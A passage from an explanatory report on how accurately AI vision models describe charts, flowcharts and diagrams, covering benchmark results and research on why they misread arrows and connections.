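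This 5% isn't directly comparable to the 18% of GPT-4V's sentences that were false on Pew charts, because a sentence often makes several claims. If every sentence made four claims, each with a 5% chance of being false, up to 20% of sentences would contain an error, which is no better than GPT-4V. Models have almost certainly improved more than this suggests, because the charts in ChartFI are far more complex than Pew's, but the two studies can't show by how much.

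### Why coverage is low

No model's coverage score reached 0.34. The score is an F1, so it falls when a description omits something in the reference and also when it adds true statements that the reference lacks. A score near one third therefore doesn't show that a description left out two thirds of what mattered.

A description's length therefore limits its score, even if every claim in it is true. The references contain roughly 22 findings each, based on a tally of the categories that Wang and colleagues list. If a model made 40 true claims that included all 22 findings, its recall would be 1, its precision 0.55 and its coverage 0.71.

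The score falls further when the model and the reference include different details. About a quarter of the findings in the references are single values. If the reference for a 100-cell heatmap gives five values and the model's description gives five others, none of them would match, even though both descriptions could be faithful and equally useful.

Some of the reference material came from the text of the papers, so the models could not derive it from the images they were given. About one finding in seven is specific to the field, such as an explanation of why a method failed. This can directly account for only a small part of the shortfall, because a description that contained everything else in the reference, and nothing more, would still score about 0.92. But the papers' text also guided Gemini 3 Pro's choice of which facts about the chart to emphasise, and the models had to infer that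 emphasis from the images alone.

The models also leave out important things. Wang and colleagues found that the models described axes and colours at length and often treated whatever stood out visually, such as the darkest cell of a heatmap, as important, whether or not it was the main finding. For charts with several panels, the models reported that the trends differed but rarely explained the differences by considering all the variables together. They were weakest at explaining causes, where the best score was 2.54 out of 5, from Gemini 3 Flash. A typical failure was to write that larger models benefit from stronger reasoning ability without connecting this to any result in the chart.

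Coverage scores may partly reflect which AI models drafted the references. The two models with the highest coverage, GPT-5.4 and Gemini 3 Flash, come from the same two families as the models that wrote the references, and may tend to select the same details. To test the references, Wang and colleagues contacted the researchers behind 441 of the charts and received 43 usable descriptions. Coverage fell overall when measured against these descriptions. The researchers wrote more about how their charts were constructed and emphasised the advantages of their own methods. The two Qwen models did comparatively well because they also wrote a lot about construction. The sample is small, but it suggests that small differences in coverage reflect the reference writers' idea of a good description. Faithfulness scores don't have this problem, since they don't depend on the references.

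### Scores on chart questions

Results on CharXiv, a benchmark that asks questions about charts from scientific papers, are available for several models newer than GPT-5.4. According to the Stanford AIMS Lab, each of the 1,000 charts in CharXiv's validation set comes with four descriptive questions, drawn from 19 templates, and one reasoning question. The descriptive questions concern basic elements of the chart, and the reasoning questions require the model to combine information from several parts of it. GPT-4o grades the descriptive answers against a rubric, while a reasoning answer must match the correct answer exactly.

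When CharXiv came out in 2024, GPT-4o answered 47.1% of the reasoning questions correctly and people answered 80.5%. Models have since passed the human score. Google reported 81.4% for Gemini 3 Pro in November 2025, as transcribed by Kellogg (2025) in *Bluesky Thread*. A month later OpenAI reported 88.7% for GPT-5.2 Thinking, according to SiliconANGLE (2025). The unofficial wiki jc-aiwiki lists 88.9% for Anthropic's Claude Fable 5, released in 2026, or 93.5% with tools. The older Claude Opus 4.8 gained more from tools, rising from 80.5% to 89.9%. Anthropic reports further improvements in vision in *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026), so the best current models may be more accurate than Fable 5.

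These scores may also overstate the models' ability. Mercor, a company that supplies data to AI developers, compared results on the original benchmark with those on an extended version that it keeps private.

| Model | Original CharXiv | Mercor's version |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 94.6% | 82.7% |
| Qwen 3.8-Max | 94.1% | 82.9% |
| GPT-5.4 | 93.4% | 82.7% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 92.1% | 82.9% |

All four lost between 9 and 12 points. The training data may have included the original questions or very similar ones, or Mercor's questions may be harder. The near-identical scores are also curious, since the models come from two companies and several releases. The models may all fail on the same difficult questions, or some of the official answers may be wrong, which would lower the maximum score equally for every model.

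A high score on questions about complicated charts is good evidence that a model can find a particular detail in one and reason about it. A model that can't do this is very unlikely to describe the same chart faithfully. But writing a description also requires the model to choose where to look, which is already specified when it answers a question.

That freedom can make a description more accurate than the model's answers to hard questions. GPT-5.4 got about one question in six wrong on Mercor's version, but only one claim in 20 wrong in ChartFI. The comparison is loose because the charts and grading differ, but a likely reason for the gap is that descriptions contain many easy claims. A model can make a dozen true statements by naming the axes, the units and the colours of six lines before it compares anything. The errors may then be mostly in the harder claims, which are often the ones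 the reader wanted.

A model describing a chart can leave out the one series that contradicts the others, or add a cause that the chart doesn't support. Neither would affect its CharXiv score.

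## Do models report boxes and arrows correctly?

The best models of 2026 can name nearly every box in a clearly drawn diagram, but they still miss or invent many of the connections. The gap was wider two years earlier. For *FlowLearn*, Pan, Zhang and colleagues (2024) generated 10,000 flowcharts by computer, each with 3 to 10 boxes, and labelled the boxes with random English words such as "pennames vesuviate". Because the labels were random, a model couldn't guess the order of the boxes from their meaning and had to read the arrows.

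The models had to rewrite each flowchart in Mermaid, a simple code that lists each arrow. The table gives the four highest-scoring models' results as percentages.

| Model | Node F1 | Edge F1 |
|---|---|---|
| Claude 3 Opus | 94 | 30 |
| Gemini Pro Vision | 75 | 25 |
| GPT-4V | 72 | 22 |
| Step-1V | 68 | 14 |

Misread labels can't explain Claude 3 Opus's low edge score. If 94% of its labels were right, both ends of an arrow should have had the right label about 88% of the time (0.94 × 0.94). For GPT-4V the same calculation gives 52%, so label errors probably lowered its score more. Pan and colleagues tested Gemini Pro Vision on 2,000 flowcharts but the other three on only 100 each, mainly because of cost. Four smaller open models had edge scores of 4% or less, partly because they didn't write valid Mermaid.

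Another test measured separately whether models could detect an arrow and whether they could tell its direction. The models judged statements such as "an arrow exists between A and B" and "an arrow points from A to B" as true or false, so guessing would be right half the time. Claude 3 Opus got 56% of the existence statements right and 34% of the direction statements. GPT-4V scored 52% and 38%, and Gemini Pro Vision scored 61% and 40%. Scores below 50% may partly reflect the marking, since an answer that contained neither "true" nor "false" counted as wrong. Even so, none of the three models showed any sign of reading direction reliably.

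Pan and colleagues also collected 3,858 flowcharts from scientific papers and checked GPT-4V's descriptions of 100 of them by hand. Only 24 descriptions had no errors, and 41% of the 597 sentences were wrong. A sentence counted as wrong only if the image contradicted it, so a plausible addition that the figure didn't support would have passed. Many of the false descriptions were logical accounts of how such a system might work, so a reader without the figure would have had little reason to doubt them.

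### Order, branches and size

A flowchart's arrows also show the order of its steps and what happens after each decision. *FlowVQA* (Singh, Chaurasia and colleagues, 2024) tested both with questions about 2,272 flowcharts, which GPT-4 made from how-to articles and computer code. The flowcharts average 19 boxes and 21 arrows. GPT-4 also wrote most of the questions, and five annotators discarded about half of those it wrote.

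The table shows how often GPT-4V answered each kind of question correctly, first with a plain prompt and then with worked examples that broke similar questions into steps.

| Question | Plain prompt | With worked examples |
|---|---|---|
| Find a fact stated in a box | 91% | 89% |
| Apply the flowchart to a described situation | 82% | 90% |
| Follow the flow forwards or backwards, usually through a decision | 64% | 81% |
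| Describe the structure of the whole flowchart, usually with a number | 41% | 47% |

A question about flow in the laboratory flowchart might be what the technician does if the sample is not stable. To answer it, a model must find the right decision, read the labels on its two branches and follow the "no" arrow to its end. GPT-4V was much better at reading the text in the boxes than at following the flow, though worked examples closed most of the gap. They helped much less with questions about the whole structure. Asking GPT-4V to reason step by step without examples raised its score on those questions to 58%, but its score on simple facts fell to 73%.

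Accuracy, averaged over all models and prompts, also declined with flowchart size, from 52% for flowcharts with up to 8 boxes to 39% for those with 35 to 44. The decline is modest, probably because many questions concern only one part of a flowchart. Size should matter more for a complete description, which has to get every part right.

To test whether models rely on the usual layout, Singh and colleagues took 1,500 questions that a model had answered correctly and redrew the flowcharts with the start at the bottom and the end at the top, keeping the connections the same. GPT-4V answered 86% correctly, and Qwen-VL-chat, a smaller open model, 76%. These losses are large enough to suggest that both models partly assumed that a process runs down the page. Some of the loss may have another cause, because the models may have got some of the original answers right by luck, and Singh and colleagues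 don't report how many they would have got right again on the original flowcharts.

### Complete diagrams in 2026

The best evidence on complete diagrams comes from Knossos, a collection of 19,200 synthetic diagrams that Guo and colleagues released in October 2026. The diagrams show food webs, computer networks, workflows, natural processes such as the movement of water and nutrients, electrical circuits and route maps. The researchers set aside 1,200 diagrams for testing, 200 of each kind, and used the rest to train their own models.

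Their program draws each diagram from a graph that follows the rules for that type of diagram. A circuit, for example, runs from power sources through control components to loads such as motors. GPT-4o screened 19,223 diagrams for legibility and rejected only 23. The models had to list every node and edge in a single response and judge direction only from visible arrowheads.

The table shows Edge F1, in percent, for four models that had no training on Knossos.

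| | GPT-5.6 | Claude Opus 5 | Qwen3-VL-32B | GPT-4o |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Food webs | 61.9 | 54.7 | 28.8 | 16.8 |
| Networks | 91.0 | 51.1 | 48.7 | 43.3 |
| Workflows | 80.5 | 85.6 | 76.4 | 46.8 |
| Natural processes | 89.6 | 96.5 | 65.8 | 43.1 |
| Circuits | 77.0 | 56.9 | 36.7 | 30.5 |
| Route maps | 86.6 | 77.5 | 71.9 | 67.0 |
| **Average Edge F1** | **81.1** | **70.4** | **54.7** | **41.2** |
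| **Average Node F1** | **96.8** | **97.4** | **96.3** | **96.6** |

All four models identify nodes about equally well. GPT-4o, released in 2024, already had a Node F1 of 96.6%, so models have since improved almost entirely on edges, where GPT-5.6 scores nearly twice as high as GPT-4o. A correct list of boxes is therefore almost no evidence that a model has the arrows right. Circuits are the one kind of diagram where models still have noticeable trouble with nodes, and the two strongest models have a Node F1 of about 90% on them.

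Neither GPT-5.6 nor Opus 5 is better at everything. Opus 5 got nearly every edge right on natural processes but scored only 51.1% on networks, where GPT-5.6 scored 91.0%. The scoring may explain part of this gap. Most network diagrams use plain lines without arrowheads, and the instructions required two edges for each line, one in each direction. If Opus 5 listed each line once and got about 77% of the lines right, it would score 51%. Guo and colleagues don't analyse its answers in this way, so this is only a possible explanation. If it is correct, the score greatly understates how well Opus 5 could describe a network in prose, where "the router is connected to the firewall" is true in both directions.

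Food webs were the hardest diagrams for GPT-5.6 and the second hardest for Opus 5, after networks. Difficult food webs have many long arrows that pass close to other species or cross without joining. A tracing test by Guo and colleagues suggests that the lines themselves are hard to follow. They told GPT-5.6 which nodes each line connected and asked it only to mark five points along the line. Its points were off by an average of about 20 pixels in circuits and 18 in food webs, but only 7 or 8 in the other four kinds of diagram. The images measure 900 by 630 pixels, so an error of 18 pixels could easily put a point on a neighbouring line. The test used only 120 diagrams, but GPT-5.6 also had its lowest edge scores on food webs and circuits.

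GPT-5.6 had very little trouble with legends. The diagrams of circuits, routes and natural processes use different line styles for different relations, such as "power" and "signal". In each of these categories, its score fell by less than one point when connections had to have the right type as well as the right endpoints. Qwen3-VL-32B, a much smaller model, lost 16 points on natural processes. GPT-5.6 was somewhat less accurate on diagrams where two nodes had several typed connections between them, with an Edge F1 of 82.1%, compared with 86.0% on diagrams without such connections.

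### Missed and invented edges

The test and training diagrams together average 23 edges. If GPT-5.6 lists 23 edges for such a diagram and scores 81%, about 19 are right, so it has missed four real edges and reported four that don't exist. It could also get that score by listing only 19 edges with 17 right, in which case it would miss six and invent two. Guo and colleagues report only the combined score, so it is unclear which pattern is more typical. At Opus 5's average of 70.4%, a list of 23 edges would contain about 16 right and seven wrong, with seven real edges missing.

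A single misread arrow often produces both a missed edge and an invented one. If a model attaches an arrow to the wrong box or reverses its direction, its list has a false edge in place of the real one. Four missed edges and four invented ones may therefore come from four misread arrows. A reader would still get four false statements and no sign that four true ones are missing.

The figure of 23 also seems to count each line without arrowheads twice, as the answer key does. A typical diagram would then have fewer than 23 visible connections, and some pairs of errors involve the same line.

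Errors become much more frequent as diagrams get harder. GPT-5.6 had an Edge F1 of 94.4% on simple diagrams, 84.9% on medium ones and 76.8% on difficult ones, which have more nodes, edges and crossings. The number of errors per diagram rises even faster than the error rate, because harder diagrams have more edges. A simple workflow in Knossos has about 10 edges and a difficult one about 30. If the average scores held for workflows, GPT-5.6 would miss about one edge in every two simple workflows and seven in each difficult one, which is about twelve times as many per workflow.

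### Diagrams that people drew

The synthetic diagrams are tidy, and their labels come from a list of only 310 names. *TopoAgent* (Guo, Zhao and colleagues, 2026), an earlier study by largely the same team, used a set of 180 real diagrams called TopoBench-180. The researchers started with over 6,000 images from school science materials, Wikipedia, research papers, web searches and internal collections, and had 4,318 after removing duplicates. GPT-4o then discarded all but 741 as unclear or unsuitable, and two annotators chose the final 180. GPT-4o drafted an answer for each diagram, and the annotators corrected the drafts by hand.

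This selection favours legible diagrams with unambiguous connections, so scores on diagrams in general are probably lower. Some errors from the drafts may also remain in the answer key. If the annotators overlooked an edge that GPT-4o had missed, a better model that reported it would wrongly lose points for inventing it.

The set contains 54 web-style diagrams, mostly food webs and similar figures with arrows, and 126 network-style diagrams, where most lines have no direction or run both ways. When they released Knossos, Guo and colleagues also tested newer models on 162 of the images, leaving out 16 diagrams from internal collections and two with faulty answers. The table gives the results in percent.

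| Model | Web-style: nodes | Web-style: edges | Network-style: nodes | Network-style: edges |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 93.3 | 32.8 | 84.1 | 54.1 |
| Qwen3-VL-32B | 96.3 | 54.7 | 87.5 | 52.3 |
| GPT-5.6 | 96.4 | 80.3 | 87.5 | 68.7 |
| Claude Opus 5 | 93.6 | 81.2 | 88.1 | 51.8 |

The two newest models do about as well on web-style diagrams as GPT-5.6 does on Knossos as a whole, and much better than they do on synthetic food webs. This may be because the real diagrams are less crowded. Many of them also come from AI2D, a public collection of school science diagrams that has been online since 2016, so the models may have seen them during training. Guo and colleagues raised a similar possibility in *TopoAgent* to explain why their method gained less on these diagrams.

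Real network diagrams are harder than the synthetic ones in Knossos, where GPT-5.6 scored 91.0%. Labels are part of the problem, since GPT-5.6's Node F1 falls from 99% on synthetic networks to 87.5% on real ones. If each label has an 87.5% chance of being right, both ends of a line are right only about 77% of the time, so an edge score much above 77% is unlikely. Real network diagrams often repeat a name, such as "switch", or put text beside an icon instead of inside a box, and either could make labels harder to match. Opus 5 scores close to 51%, as it did on synthetic networks, so it may again have listed each undirected line only once.

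The older models missed edges somewhat more often than they invented them. On web-style diagrams, 38% of the edges GPT-4o reported were right, and it found 30% of the real ones. On network-style diagrams, these figures were 58% and 47%. Comparable figures for GPT-5.6 and Opus 5 are not available, but tests on software diagrams show that omissions are common in newer models too.

### Software architecture

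Software engineers use diagrams to show a system's parts, how those parts exchange data and what a database contains. Ouyang, Jahangirova and colleagues (2026) collected 154 of these diagrams for *Benchmarking and Evaluating VLMs for Software Architecture Diagram Understanding* and spent about 160 hours writing out their contents by hand. They then tested 11 models on 2,431 questions. The diagrams average 12 components and 12 connections, so they are no larger than those in Knossos.

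Gemini 3 Flash did best, with 70.2% of its answers exactly right. Claude Sonnet 4.5 scored 56.4% and GPT-4o-mini 17.8%. The study tested mostly small or fast models and did not include GPT-5.6 or Opus 5, so its results are better evidence about cheap models than about the best available. Almost every model became less accurate as diagrams got larger. Gemini 3 Flash scored 78.5% on database diagrams but 63.6% on diagrams of how a system behaves, where the answer more often depends on following a flow.

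Many questions ask for a set, such as every component inside a certain group. Gemini 3 Flash gave exactly the right set 58% of the time. Another 21% of its answers were incomplete but listed only correct items, and it almost never gave a complete list with extra items. Incomplete lists are hard to detect. If a description says that a payment service sends data to a database and a mail server, a reader can't tell from that sentence that the diagram has a third arrow to an outside company.

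The stronger models could usually say which label appeared on the arrow between two named components, but they did worse when given a label and asked to find its arrow. They also had trouble saying which component contained a given attribute or function. The models can read the text but make mistakes in working out which box or line it belongs to. A description can therefore quote every label correctly and still attach some of them to the wrong parts of the diagram.

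Ouyang and colleagues examined 200 wrong answers to see which diagram features led to them. Overlapping arrows appeared in 33% of the cases, arrows that did not point to the right in 32%, several arrows close together in 25% and long arrows in 24%. They then built 15 new test cases for each feature. The table shows how many each model got right.

| Model | Long arrow | Several arrows | Not pointing right | Overlapping |
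|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite | 14 | 13 | 3 | 5 |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 13 | 6 | 2 | 3 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 6 | 5 | 5 | 2 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 2 | 3 | 6 | 4 |
| GPT-5 nano | 7 | 2 | 3 | 1 |

No model got more than 6 of 15 right when the arrow did not point to the right, or more than 5 when arrows overlapped. With so few cases, a difference of two or three between models means little. The researchers chose to test features that had already caused failures, so the scores don't estimate how often models go wrong on ordinary diagrams. But they show that a model that can follow a long arrow across the page may still fail on one that points left or upwards. This fits Singh and colleagues' result with upside-down flowcharts, and both suggest that models rely on the usual direction of reading instead of the arrowhead.

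### Engineering drawings

An engineering drawing often shows a machine taken apart, with a leader line connecting each part to a number. A separate table names the parts. *Enginuity* (Kumar, Motiyani and colleagues, 2026) collected 2,056 of these drawings from ten US military manuals and tested four models on 494 of them. The models saw only the drawing and had to list every numbered part with its name, part number and quantity.

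The models found between 61% and 87% of the numbers, depending on the model and the prompt. GPT-5.2 had the lowest result because it often stopped after 10 or 15 items of a much longer list. Asking it to list the numbers before answering raised its score from 61% to 82%. Wiring diagrams were the hardest type, with an average of 62% across all models and prompts. Kumar and colleagues suggest this is because many of them identify parts by wire labels and connector codes instead of simple numbers, but only 26 of the drawings were wiring diagrams.

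A model could score well on finding the numbers just by counting upwards, because parts usually have consecutive numbers and the measure does not penalise numbers that aren't in the drawing. The measure also doesn't check whether a number goes with the right part. Kumar and colleagues found that models often gave the right name or part number but assigned it to the wrong item, mostly in drawings with dense, overlapping leader lines. A leader line connects a number to a part, so this is the same kind of mistake as attaching an arrow to the wrong box. A mechanic who relied on the model's answer could order or fit the wrong component.

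The models' names for the parts matched the manuals poorly, with a word-overlap score of at most 0.18 out of 1. This is weak evidence that they misread the diagrams, because the names were in a table the models did not see, so they had to recognise each part from its shape. An answer such as "self-locking nut" also lost points because the manual's wording was "NUT, SELF-LOCKING, HE". The main test also does not measure whether models understand how the parts fit together.

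### Is direction still a problem?

In their October 2026 study, Guo and colleagues conclude that the direction of arrows is "no longer a major bottleneck for current models". They base this on comparing three groups of the 200 route maps in the Knossos test set. GPT-5.6 had an Edge F1 of 86.7% on the 132 maps with one-way routes, 86.7% on the 37 with two-way routes and 86.2% on the 31 with both. The only other model in the comparison was one the researchers had trained on Knossos.

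The reasoning is sensible but not conclusive. A model can't report a route backwards on a map where every route runs both ways, so if GPT-5.6 often reversed arrows, it should do worse on the one-way maps, and it doesn't. But the comparison doesn't count reversed arrows, and different errors could produce equal scores. Suppose a model finds every route on both kinds of map. If it reversed 5% of the arrows on the one-way maps, its Edge F1 there would be 95%. If it also listed 19% of the two-way routes in only one direction, its Edge F1 on those maps would be 95% as well.

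The three groups may also differ in ways unrelated to direction, such as how crowded the maps are, and two of the groups are small. Route maps are among the easier diagrams for GPT-5.6, so the result may not extend to food webs, where the model scores 25 points lower and arrows cross more often.

Two months earlier, Guo and colleagues had reached nearly the opposite conclusion. *TopoAgent* called direction "a key source of hallucination" on web-style diagrams, based on older models that identified the nodes well but did badly on the arrows. That study did not count reversed arrows either. GPT-4o's edge score was about 20 points lower on web-style diagrams, where direction matters most, than on network-style ones. GPT-5.6 and Opus 5 do better on the web-style diagrams, which have arrows. Both conclusions could be right for the models tested if the strongest models have learned to read arrowheads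 and weaker ones have not.

Results for small models support this distinction, although most of these results are old. In Pan and colleagues' 2024 test, DeepSeek-VL-7B judged 57% of the statements about direction correctly, which is barely better than guessing, and InternLM-XComposer2-VL-7B reached 67%. Small open models have improved but still do badly on diagrams full of arrows. Qwen3-VL-8B had an Edge F1 of 27.5% on the food webs in Knossos, although it identified 99% of the species. That score doesn't separate reversed arrows from arrows attached to the wrong species, so we can't tell from it how much of the problem is direction.

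The simplest way to measure how many points a model loses through arrow direction alone would be to score each answer twice, once as usual and once ignoring direction, and take the difference. Guo and colleagues have the answers needed for this comparison but don't report it.

GPT-5.6 probably has less trouble with the direction of arrows than with which boxes a line connects, at least in neatly drawn diagrams. There is no good evidence yet that this is true of other models, or of arrows that overlap or point left. A single reversed arrow can also matter more than its effect on the score suggests, since in a food web, for example, it swaps predator and prey.

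## Why do models get connections wrong?

Some wrong connections begin with a misread box. Guo and colleagues measured this with a small model they had trained on Knossos to list the boxes first and then connect them. On 162 real diagrams, its Edge F1 was 60.9% when it used its own list of boxes and 78.2% when the researchers supplied a correct list. The correct list closed less than half of the gap to 100%, so the model also made mistakes in connecting boxes whose names it had right.

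Models could get connections wrong for four reasons. A model may have information about a line but fail to use it. It may fall back on background knowledge of the subject. It may drift to a nearby line or label. It may also make more mistakes as its output gets longer. More than one explanation can be true, and strong and weak models may fail for different reasons.

### Information that goes unused

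Linear probing tests whether a model's internal state contains a particular piece of information. To test for the direction of an arrow between two nodes, A and B, researchers take these steps:

1. Draw many diagrams, some with an arrow from A to B and others with an arrow from B to A.
2. Run each diagram through the model and record a hidden state, which is the vector that the model computes at one layer for one image patch or one word.
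3. Train a simple classifier, the probe, to predict the direction from the vector. For each possible answer, the probe multiplies every number in the vector by a weight and adds up the results: score = w₁h₁ + w₂h₂ + … + wₙhₙ + b. The answer with the highest score is its prediction. Training adjusts the weights w and the constant b but leaves the model alone.
4. Test the probe on new diagrams.

If the probe predicts the arrow's direction better than chance, the hidden state contains information about direction. The probe has to be simple because a more powerful classifier might compute the direction from cruder information, such as the positions of the arrowhead and the two nodes.

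Yoshida, Kudo and colleagues (2026), in *Signals Are Present, Predictions Fail*, applied this method to synthetic diagrams with five nodes, each labelled with a letter. They tested 11 properties, mainly in Qwen3-VL 8B, a small open model. Before probing, they asked the model about each property directly. The table gives the percentage of correct answers before and after further training on 4,900 such questions.

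| Property | Guessing | Original model | Language model trained | Vision encoder trained too |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Colour of a node | 12.5 | 95.5 | 99.0 | 93.5 |
| Shape of a node | 20.0 | 78.4 | 86.8 | 85.0 |
| Number of arrows into a node | 20.0 | 53.7 | 71.1 | 63.8 |
| Number of arrows out of a node | 20.0 | 40.6 | 66.0 | 68.3 |
| Colour of an edge | 12.5 | 80.6 | 90.6 | 91.6 |
| Solid or dashed edge | 50.0 | 85.7 | 91.1 | 91.5 |
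| Whether an edge exists | 50.0 | 81.2 | 86.1 | 87.8 |
| Direction of an edge | 50.0 | 53.9 | 70.8 | 72.7 |
| Whether a two-step path exists | 50.0 | 55.9 | 59.1 | 68.0 |
| Number of nodes labelled A | 20.0 | 78.7 | 79.9 | 77.3 |
| Number of edges | 20.0 | 83.8 | 88.3 | 87.8 |

The original model could usually detect an edge but did little better than chance at identifying the edge's direction. Three other small models scored between 49.5% and 50.0% on direction.

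In pilot runs, some probes scored 100% without doing the task. For example, a probe for the colour of node A output the colour in whichever patch it received. Yoshida and colleagues therefore added an equal number of training diagrams that lacked the relevant node or edge, which the probe had to identify as absent. They also tested the probes on arrangements of nodes not used in training.

Different properties became readable in different parts of the model. Probes could read a node's colour and shape from the vision encoder's patches around that node, and the number of edges from almost any patch, even blank background. Properties of a particular edge were hard to read from any single patch. An edge's direction became readable only when the language model processed the question "What is the direction of the edge between node A and node B?" Probe accuracy rose sharply at the words naming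 the two nodes, which suggests that the model gathers the relevant information once it has the names. The model's answers about direction were still close to guesswork. For two-step paths, even the probes were only slightly better than chance, so the signal itself is weak in that case.

A successful probe shows that a hidden state contains information, but not that the model uses it. To test for use, Yoshida and colleagues took the patches where a probe had beaten chance and replaced their hidden states with an average vector, which carries no information about any particular image. For comparison, they did the same to an equal number of random patches. Replacing the chosen patches lowered accuracy more than replacing random ones did, by up to 56 extra points for node shape, 33 for edge colour and 24 for the number of incoming arrows. The model therefore uses the information the probes found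 about these properties.

This test can't show whether the model uses the signal for direction or for two-step paths, because its accuracy on those questions was already near chance and could hardly fall further. Accuracy on whether an edge exists could have fallen much more, but the extra loss was never more than 2.5 points. The patches that a probe picks out may therefore not be the ones the model relies on.

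The researchers repeated the experiments on flowcharts with up to 10 boxes, adapted from Singh and colleagues' collection. Qwen3-VL 8B scored exactly 50% on edge direction and on multi-step paths, and 53% on whether an edge exists. Probes beat chance on all ten properties tested, including in the vision encoder this time. In the language model, the signals for edge direction and existence appeared in the middle layers and faded before the last layer, which may be why they had so little effect on the answers. Interventions lowered accuracy on the six properties where the model had clearly beaten chance, but again revealed nothing about direction.

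The flowchart result is weaker than it sounds because every question about direction concerned the same two boxes, "Return True" and "End", in variants of one flowchart. The researchers also took the best of many patches, some of which would beat chance by luck. On 200 test images, a probe that guessed randomly between two answers would score at least 55% about 9% of the time.

The extra training gives better evidence that the language model leaves information unused. When Yoshida and colleagues trained only the language model, accuracy on direction rose from 53.9% to 70.8%. The vision encoder had not changed, so its output must already have contained information about direction that the language model had not used. Training the encoder as well added only two points on direction but nine on two-step paths, so the encoder seems to be part of the problem for paths.

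Models may get connections wrong partly because they rarely see text about arrows. Yoshida and colleagues searched the training data of LLaVA-1.5, an older open model, and found that only 161 of 558,128 pre-training examples described an arrow's direction. Of the 665,298 examples used later for instruction tuning, 646 did. They searched only the text and only one model's data, so this explanation is plausible but not established.

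Some image encoders may not capture the direction of arrows. *Can Visual Encoder Learn to See Arrows?* (2025) tested encoders on their own with linear probes, which recovered node labels easily but identified direction with roughly chance accuracy. After one encoder was trained on diagrams, accuracy on direction reached 86%. The original encoders may have lacked this information, or they may have stored it in a form that a linear probe can't extract.

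All this internal evidence comes from small open models, because outside researchers can't inspect the hidden states of GPT-5.6 or Claude Opus 5. The findings may not apply to those models, since GPT-5.6 at least seems to have much less trouble with direction. Yoshida and colleagues also named the two nodes in their questions, which a request for a description doesn't do.

### Background knowledge in place of looking

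A model that can't read an arrow may still guess correctly where it points. If a diagram contains grass and a rabbit, the model can answer that the rabbit eats the grass without reading the arrow. Hou and colleagues tested whether models rely on such guesses, using synthetic diagrams with 2 to 9 entities and random arrows, and 1,001 real diagrams from sciences such as ecology, physics and geology. Each question had four options, so random guessing would score 25%.

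The tests differed in how much background knowledge could help. In one set of synthetic diagrams, arrows joined only things with related meanings. Some questions about the real diagrams could be answered just by looking, such as which entity is connected to "Fish". Others also drew on background knowledge, such as which animal is not a predator of krill. The table gives the percentage of correct answers.

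| Question | Average of nine models | GPT-4o |
|---|---|---|
| Entities in synthetic diagrams | 87.5 | 99.2 |
| Connections, random arrows | 58.9 | 76.6 |
| Connections, arrows between related things | 70.9 | 82.8 |
| Connections in real diagrams, only looking required | 60.0 | 73.9 |
| Connections in real diagrams, knowledge also required | 68.7 | 84.1 |

The models did better on real diagrams than on synthetic ones, and better on questions that require knowledge than on questions that don't, even though real diagrams are more complicated and knowledge questions should be harder. On questions about entities in real diagrams, the difference was only about three points. Knowledge also helped little on questions that asked for a number of connections, which makes sense, since a model can't work out how many arrows are in a diagram from knowing that foxes eat rabbits.

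In real diagrams, the models' accuracy on connections fell as the number of entities rose, while their accuracy on entities held steady. Hou and colleagues take this as further evidence that the models don't understand relations, but crowded lines would also lower accuracy on connections.

These comparisons show that knowledge raises scores when it agrees with the diagram. A more worrying possibility is that models ignore the diagram when the two conflict, but the evidence for this is thin. Hou and colleagues tested GPT-4o on one food web with its original arrows, with no arrows, and with random arrows. The model's answers to two questions were the same for all three versions. Naming the usual predator is a reasonable guess when there are no arrows and no option to decline, but it is an error when the arrows are random. However, this result comes from a single diagram and a model from 2024.

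Background knowledge can't be the whole explanation. The models that Yoshida and colleagues tested failed on nodes named A and B, where such knowledge couldn't help. Most arrows in the Knossos food webs follow real feeding relations, yet food webs were GPT-5.6's worst category. Knowledge might even hurt there, because the difficult food webs have 16 or 17 species but only 14 to 22 arrows, and a model could easily list many more plausible feeding relations than the artist drew. Checking whether the invented arrows are biologically plausible would show how often models add arrows from background knowledge.

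### Nearby lines and labels

There is little direct evidence for another suspected cause, that models simply connect labels that lie close together. In Ouyang and colleagues' tests, the best model followed nearly all of the long arrows, which it could hardly have done by joining each box to its nearest neighbour. This counts against proximity as a general explanation, but other models failed on most of the long arrows and may be connecting nearby labels.

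There is much better evidence that models stray from one line to another nearby. In *VLMs Trace Without Tracking*, Hong, Kim and colleagues (2026) asked six models to follow a wire from a port to a component and name the coloured dots along it in order. No wires crossed or overlapped. Gemini 3 Flash traced 76.7% of the wires correctly, GPT-5.4 51.8% and Claude Sonnet 4.5 12.5%. Depending on the model, 40% to 54% of the errors were jumps, in which the model started on the right wire and switched to a neighbouring one.

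The researchers then wound a single spiral with eight dots more tightly, keeping its length the same. The table shows how often each model got the full sequence right.

| | Loosest spiral | Tightest spiral |
|---|---|---|
| People | 100.0% | 98.6% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 96.0% | 48.3% |
| GPT-5.4 | 94.7% | 20.3% |
| Kimi-K3 | 91.3% | 8.7% |

Only the spacing between turns changed, so crowding must have caused the decline. Reasoning before answering raised GPT-5.4's score on the tightest spiral by 55.5 points but helped most other models much less. Even GPT-5.4 tended to reconstruct the spiral from rings instead of following the line, and it used nearly seven times as much reasoning as it did on the loosest spiral.

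Probes suggest that the vision encoder loses some of the information about where a line goes before it reaches the language model. Qwen3-VL-8B followed a line perfectly when it was alone and 98% of the time with one other line nearby, but only 28% of the time with two. Probes could always read the colour of the current dot from its patch, but the best probe in the vision encoder predicted the next dot's colour 57.0% of the time when the line was alone, 48.4% with one neighbour and 36.6% with two. Other shapes in place of the extra lines had little effect on tracing, so clutter alone wasn't the cause.

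In *EdgeFlow*, Dou, Hassani and Wei (2026) blame these errors on dividing images into patches, which breaks up thin lines and arrowheads. But Hong and colleagues found that doubling the resolution of the spirals made no substantial difference.

Crossings appear to cause models more difficulty than crowding. *TraversalBench* (Petrova, Chen and Soljačić, 2026) required models to list labelled points along a path in order. They had the most difficulty where the path crossed itself. Nearby lines had a weaker effect, which grew when combined with other difficulties. The models also tended to read from left to right. The same bias may explain why models in Ouyang and colleagues' study did so badly on arrows that pointed another way.

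Tracing dots is an artificial task, but jumps between lines would produce the kinds of errors that models make in diagrams. A model that switches to a neighbouring line will often end at a neighbouring box, so researchers can't tell from its answer alone whether it switched lines or connected two labels because they are close. They could test this by drawing lines that run side by side but end far apart.

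### Long outputs

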